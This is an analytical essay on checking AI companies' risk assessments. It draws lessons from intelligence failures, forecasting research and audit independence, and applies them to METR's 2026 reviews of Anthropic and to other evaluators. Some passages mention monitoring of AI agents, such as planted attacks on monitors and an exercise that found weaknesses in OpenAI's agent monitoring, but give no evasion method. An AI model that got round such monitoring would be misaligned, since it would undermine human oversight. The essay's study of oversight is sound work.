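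On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli army's inquiries, published in February 2025, found that officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and preferred quiet. At worst, they had expected a ground attack to cross the border at up to eight points, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. The army had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year earlier but judged that Hamas could not carry it out.

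The New York Times reported in November 2023 that a veteran signals intelligence analyst had warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised the analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative". According to Israeli press reports, the review unit also circulated warnings about Hamas in the weeks before the attack, though none gave a date or described a raid on this scale. If those reports are right, the unit did its job but made little difference. The army found that analysts and commanders shared the same belief, and a handful of officers who could write papers but not change an assessment had little chance of shifting it.

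People whose job is to disagree may also be easier to ignore. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups in which one member really held a minority view with groups in which a member only played devil's advocate. The groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions.

Dissenters can also be wrong. In 1976, critics who thought the CIA was underrating the Soviet threat persuaded its director, George H. W. Bush, to let outside experts write a rival assessment from the same secret files. The best-known group, Team B, worked under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235, according to Anne Cahn's 1993 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Team B also found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound,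 and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have deployed one already, the same mistake the CIA later made about weapons it believed Iraq was hiding.

A 1989 internal review found that the CIA had overestimated the pace of Soviet nuclear modernisation every year from 1974 to 1986, so Team B was pushing estimates that were already too high further in the wrong direction. Its organisers had picked members known for taking a harsher view, and the team reached harsher conclusions than the CIA. Pipes continued to defend Team B's reading of Soviet military doctrine.

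Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team is something like an official dissenter, and Claude's review of the August report served a similar purpose. Anthropic agreed with Claude's criticisms but said it had no time to address them in more detail, so its problem seems closer to Israel's than to Team B's. It could refuse to publish a rating until somebody has answered each objection in writing. If it also recruited outside dissenters, it would help to include some who think the company is too pessimistic.

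### Forecasts that somebody scores

A probability is easier to score than a forecast like "a crackdown is likely", which is hard to mark right or wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

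The score rewards honesty. Someone who really thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so:

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Saying 90 per cent to sound decisive raises the expected score to 0.25. Scoring therefore also gives modest protection against politicisation, because an assessor who shades a forecast to please the boss will score worse on average.

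From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the American intelligence community ran a tournament in which university teams forecast hundreds of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), it beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. Less than an hour of training improved people's scores by roughly 10 per cent. The project also put the top 2 per cent of its forecasters in teams, and most of them kept doing well.

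The tournament is good evidence that training, teamwork and averaging improve forecasts, but weak evidence that intelligence analysts are bad at forecasting. These "superforecasters" are often said to have beaten analysts with access to secrets by 30 per cent. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found that this figure compared the project's best way of combining forecasts with a thinly traded prediction market for analysts. When both sides used a market, they did about equally well.

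In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, mostly on the Middle East and Africa, to which analysts had attached probabilities at the time. About 94 per cent gave the actual outcome better than even odds. The main fault was too little confidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened more often than they said, especially when the question mattered more to policy.

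Barnes had managed the analysts, but the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion of the analysts. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only events the analysts thought to forecast, and many of the questions were easy. An analyst who predicted each month that the Shah would still be in power at month's end would have had an excellent record for decades.

Risk assessors would have the same difficulty with catastrophe. An assessor who puts the chance of one this year at 1 per cent scores 0.0001 if none happens, and one who says 5 per cent scores 0.0025. Both scores are almost perfect, and many years without a catastrophe would have to pass before anyone could tell which assessor was better. Assessors would need to forecast events that bear on the risk but happen more often. Anthropic's assessors could predict what the next model will score on CoBench, what share of planted attacks the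 company's monitors will catch, or how many incidents a new search of old transcripts will find.

Anthropic already makes some forecasts of this kind. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which includes forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic could file these forecasts with METR and publish them after the model's release, when they should be less useful to competitors.

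The questions would need careful wording. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR put Anthropic's progress at about twice its old rate. A fair judge could hardly score Greenblatt's forecast against that estimate, because METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3, and because the overall rate of progress is not the same as AI's contribution to it.

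Good forecasters also have a poor record on AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason for assessors to check their forecasts against outcomes, since many of them could be wrong in the same direction without knowing it.

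### Redrawing the organisation chart

Congress reorganised American intelligence in 2004. It created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies, which the head of the CIA had previously done while also running the CIA. It also made the National Counterterrorism Center responsible for combining what the agencies knew about terrorism. Congress did this in response to 9/11, when nobody had that responsibility.

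A real test came on 25 December 2009, when a Nigerian, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, but his bomb failed. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria the month before, and the government had separate reports that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning something with a Nigerian. The State Department misspelled his name and so did not notice at first that he had a US visa. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted 14 points of failure and found that the new centre was not adequately organised for its task. The White House review concluded that the agencies had shared the information but nobody had put it together.

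Information sharing may have improved after that. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of high-risk problems in 2005, and removed it in 2017. It based the removal on whether agencies had carried out their plans for sharing, which is easier to establish than whether sharing stopped any attacks. Aviation security, surveillance and the war against al-Qaeda all changed in the same years, and without a comparison case it is hard to separate their effects from those of sharing.

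The Detroit case is the most useful part of this record for AI companies, because moving information to one place had not made anyone responsible for following up each lead. OpenAI's new rules on who must respond to an alert address that problem more directly than a new department would. The company can also test the rules at any time by sending a false alert and seeing what happens, which nobody could do with the 2004 law.

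### What outside reviewers may see and publish

METR reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026, and the terms changed a good deal over the year.

| Review | What METR had to work with | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, February to March | The four companies' strongest internal models, with their written reasoning, and non-public information | Leave silently or redact its own information, but not approve the report |
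| Review of the August report's misalignment section, 20 October | The internal version of the report only | Veto or redact the review |
| Assessment of AI research, 5 November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Decline requests and redact non-public information |
| Resident team, from 15 October | Access much like that of employees | Require some redactions |

In the pilot early in the year, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. But it also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR openly said it did this because it depends on "strong working relationships" with them.

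Anthropic never used its veto over the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after the company commented, and say that none of their conclusions changed. That is reassuring about this review, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future.

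In November Anthropic used a lesser power, redaction, but the effect was larger. It removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR, which could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say where redactions mattered. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A year earlier, METR had found Anthropic's redactions to its pilot report small and, on balance, justified.

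The commercial reason is serious because publishing the details could help rivals go faster and so add to the danger METR was studying. But it also makes the evidence harder to publish as AI research speeds up, which is when outsiders most need it.

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued the opposite in September. She wrote that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that rival companies can copy what works, outside scientists can reach their own view, and everyone can see whether the evaluators are any good. If evaluators report only a verdict, companies have no reason to prefer a tough evaluator. She recognised that some redactions were unavoidable. The November assessment still fell far short of her aim, and METR itself said that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

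### Has outside review worked?

Outside review has corrected some mistakes. An early version of METR's review of the 2025 pilot report listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some by then. METR (2026) later found the miscounted survey answer in the February 2026 report. It then published its review both as first written and as updated for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so that readers could see Anthropic's original argument. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on an exercise that found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems.

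These successes don't show how much the reviewers missed. A company could estimate that by planting a few errors in a draft and counting how many the reviewers find, but none has reported doing so. METR also wrote that the practices used in the 2025 review would not be robust to a developer trying to game them.

Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) for putting outsiders inside the companies. It points out that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but its point about timing is right.

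On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's first such arrangement. Six METR staff now have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money.

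### Is METR independent enough?

In September, Amodei compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it isn't. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.

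Gyges also objects to METR's personal and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models. Its recent funding included ten million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation, which had received money from Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved intended the money for METR from the start, but admits having no proof.

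The essay is convincing about METR's lack of power but less so about its motives. METR has repeatedly published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, including that the company's evidence was inadequate and that its models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. METR has also agreed each time that the risk was low, but an independent reviewer would have done the same if the risk really was low, so the agreement doesn't settle the question of motive.

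The November assessment supports the complaints about staffing and power. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on it. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so there was no bad finding to suppress, but a bank could not have cancelled part of an inspection in this way.

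One member of the METR team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses this case to criticise the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Under the forum's checklist, evaluators only have to say whether they work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR did more than the checklist required by disclosing the talks and having a colleague without the conflict review the person's work.

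The standard would also let one AI company control an evaluator that examines its rival, as long as the evaluator disclosed the stake. OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its resident assessors in November, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. As Bak-Coleman (2026) acknowledges in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Bak-Coleman notes that the Forum's model also borrows from the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, but those inspectors are federal employees.

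The best experiment on independence comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with 473 plants, published in 2013. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

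Unlike the Gujarat auditors before the reform, METR doesn't depend on fees from the companies it evaluates, but the companies still choose it, and it wants them to invite it back. Bot Mutiny notes METR's own warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A fund that paid evaluators and assigned them to companies would remove some of that pressure. Repeating the measurements, the other half of the Gujarat remedy, would be harder. Pollution is easy to measure a second time, but two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about the risk from a model.

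### Auditors inside the company

A company could also employ its own auditors who don't answer to its managers. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team that reports directly to the board. The team would check whether the people assessing a model's danger use sound methods, rather than assess the danger itself. In Schuett's example, a head of research plays down a model's risk because releasing it would help their career. The board's members, who mostly work part-time, would not know. The chief auditor could tell them that the method behind a risk rating was flawed, and no executive could block the message.

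Internal auditors could see trade secrets that a company would never show an outsider, and they would be there all year. They might have noticed that a software flag had switched off the filters on contractors' conversations. But they would still be employees, with colleagues and shares in the company, and their reports would normally stay private. Schuett therefore wants them in addition to outside reviewers.

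The evidence that internal audit would help is thin, as Schuett admits. In a survey of 51 experts, 86 per cent agreed that companies like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should have an internal audit team, but the survey measured opinion, not the effect of audits. Most listed companies have internal auditors, but in 2023 Schuett found no public sign that any of these three did. Anthropic has since gone public, though a team that checks its accounts would not necessarily examine how it rates the risk from misalignment.

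Outside auditors have had more official backing than the internal team that Schuett proposes. Anthropic says that it and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge without setting up an internal team.
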